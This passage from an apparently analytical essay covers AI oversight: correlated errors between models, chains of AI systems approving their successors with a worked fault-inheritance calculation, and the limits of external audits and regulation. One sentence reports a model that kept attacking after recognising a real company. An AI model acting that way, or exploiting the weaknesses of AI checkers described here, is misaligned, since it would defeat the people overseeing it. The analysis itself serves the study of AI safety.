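In the second row, both programs are wrong on 6% of wrists and both are right on 86%, so 6 of every 92 accepted answers are wrong. The program in the last row makes twice as many mistakes as the one in the second row and sends more than three times as many cases to the radiologist, but it leaves fewer than half as many errors among the accepted answers. A hospital that judged the two arrangements by how often the programs agreed would choose the worse one.

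### How often models make the same mistakes

Evidence suggests that language models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong, so that models did not count as similar just because both were usually right. The correlation was substantially higher for models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and also for more accurate models. If this pattern continues, models' remaining mistakes will become more alike as they improve, and one model will become less useful for catching another's. The researchers mention as a possible complication that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and better models may give those answers more often.

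*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar pattern in a test of legal knowledge. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and made mistakes independently, their majority vote would be right more than 99% of the time.

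At least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, and the paper presents this as showing that the models collectively "know" the answer. But if 15 people guessed at random on four-option questions, at least one of them would be right almost 99% of the time. A user who doesn't know the answer also can't tell which of the 15 models to believe.

Models can appear to share an error when the test itself is flawed. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models' answers to a test of more than 12,000 problems and found 160 problems that every model got wrong. If the models had picked at random among the nine wrong options, the most popular option would have attracted about 23% of them. Instead, all 37 chose the same option on one problem, and 36 did so on six others. The paper attributes such agreement to flaws in the test. Near-unanimous disagreement with an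 answer key is therefore a good reason to recheck the key, but it doesn't prove the key wrong, because models that learned from similar text may share a misconception.

These results support using a checker that works differently from the system it checks. A model from another developer is a modest improvement on a second copy of the same model. A proof checker, a CT scan or a direct attempt to connect to the internet is much better, because these methods are unlikely to share errors that came from training on the same text.

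### Chains of AI systems

Under a deference argument, people would rely on AI advisors to judge whether other AI systems are safe. Clymer and colleagues compare this with a regulator's reliance on human experts. The developer must first show that the advisor's judgments about safety are at least as reliable as those of human decision-makers, and that the advisor gives them consistently. If independent evidence supports both claims, the argument isn't circular.

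The method could be extended by having people check one system thoroughly, then having that system approve a slightly more capable one, which approves the next, and so on. Goldman accepts similar reasoning about human experts. He holds that a novice who has verified that some people are experts can reasonably infer that those they train or recommend are experts too. But teachers can pass on mistakes as well as knowledge, and whether a chain of AI systems can be trusted depends largely on whether faults pass from one system to the next.

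An invented example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that people have made sure that the first system is sound. Each new system has a 20% chance of a serious fault when its developers build it. A sound system detects 90% of faults in the next and never rejects a sound one, and if it finds a fault, the developers start again. Of the systems that a sound checker approves, about 2.4% are faulty:

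(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 0.024

Suppose also that a faulty system approves anything. If the faults are unrelated, a faulty checker's successor still has an 80% chance of being sound, so the chain can recover, and the chance that the tenth new system is faulty is only about 3%. But if every successor of a faulty system inherits the fault, the chain never recovers, and that chance rises to about 22%, even though each system has its predecessor's approval.

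AI systems can easily inherit faults from earlier models, because developers use those models to write training examples and grade new models' answers. To address this risk, OpenAI's guidelines say that developers should be able to identify everything they used a misaligned model for, including writing data and grading, so that they can remove its effects, according to IT之家. That would let developers repair a chain of models after somebody discovers a fault. To discover it, they need a check from outside the chain, such as people testing every third system themselves. Asking the tenth system whether the first was sound would not help, because the only reason to believe the tenth is a series of approvals that began with the first.

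### What outside auditors can see

An outside audit can break such a chain, or supply the independent check that a system card lacks, but only if the auditor sees enough. Outsiders mostly have access to outputs. Anthropic's external partners build test environments and help to run some of its cyber evaluations. The METR review that Anthropic was discussing would give METR all the transcripts and let it question the models involved. This should establish what the models did, but not necessarily why training produced a model that kept attacking after it had recognised a real company.

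Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, which may give them more access. InfoCom reported in September that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had publicly supported his proposals. These evaluators could in principle collect design evidence first-hand by examining training data, watching a training run and talking to the engineers. Without agreed standards, however, readers cannot tell from the term "independent evaluator" whether someone saw the training data or only used the finished model. Evaluators who depend on the company for access may also hesitate to criticise it, so Goldman's question about interests applies here too.

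Laws could make access compulsory. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, said that OpenAI wanted mandatory national safety requirements in the United States and would support state legislation until Congress acted. California's law on frontier AI and the EU AI Act already impose some duties, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses catastrophic and systemic risks under them. The framework applies to models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to those it uses internally. But even under a legal duty, the company is still assessing its own models. The international standards that OpenAI proposed in September would not change this, since the company said it did not intend them as licensing, compulsory checks before release or approval of models.

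OpenAI's leaders went further in a proposal that InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) described in December. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate each time a model was about to pass an agreed level of capability. The proposal left open who would enforce this and what part governments would play. OpenAI favours setting the levels using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning.

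OpenAI published its models' perplexity scores to help develop a common measure, but it calculated them with internal code, so outsiders could not verify them. An evaluator inside the company could rerun the code and use Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud's tests to confirm which data produced a model. Those tests don't work for reinforcement learning, however, which is the stage of training that OpenAI's safety cases are meant to cover.
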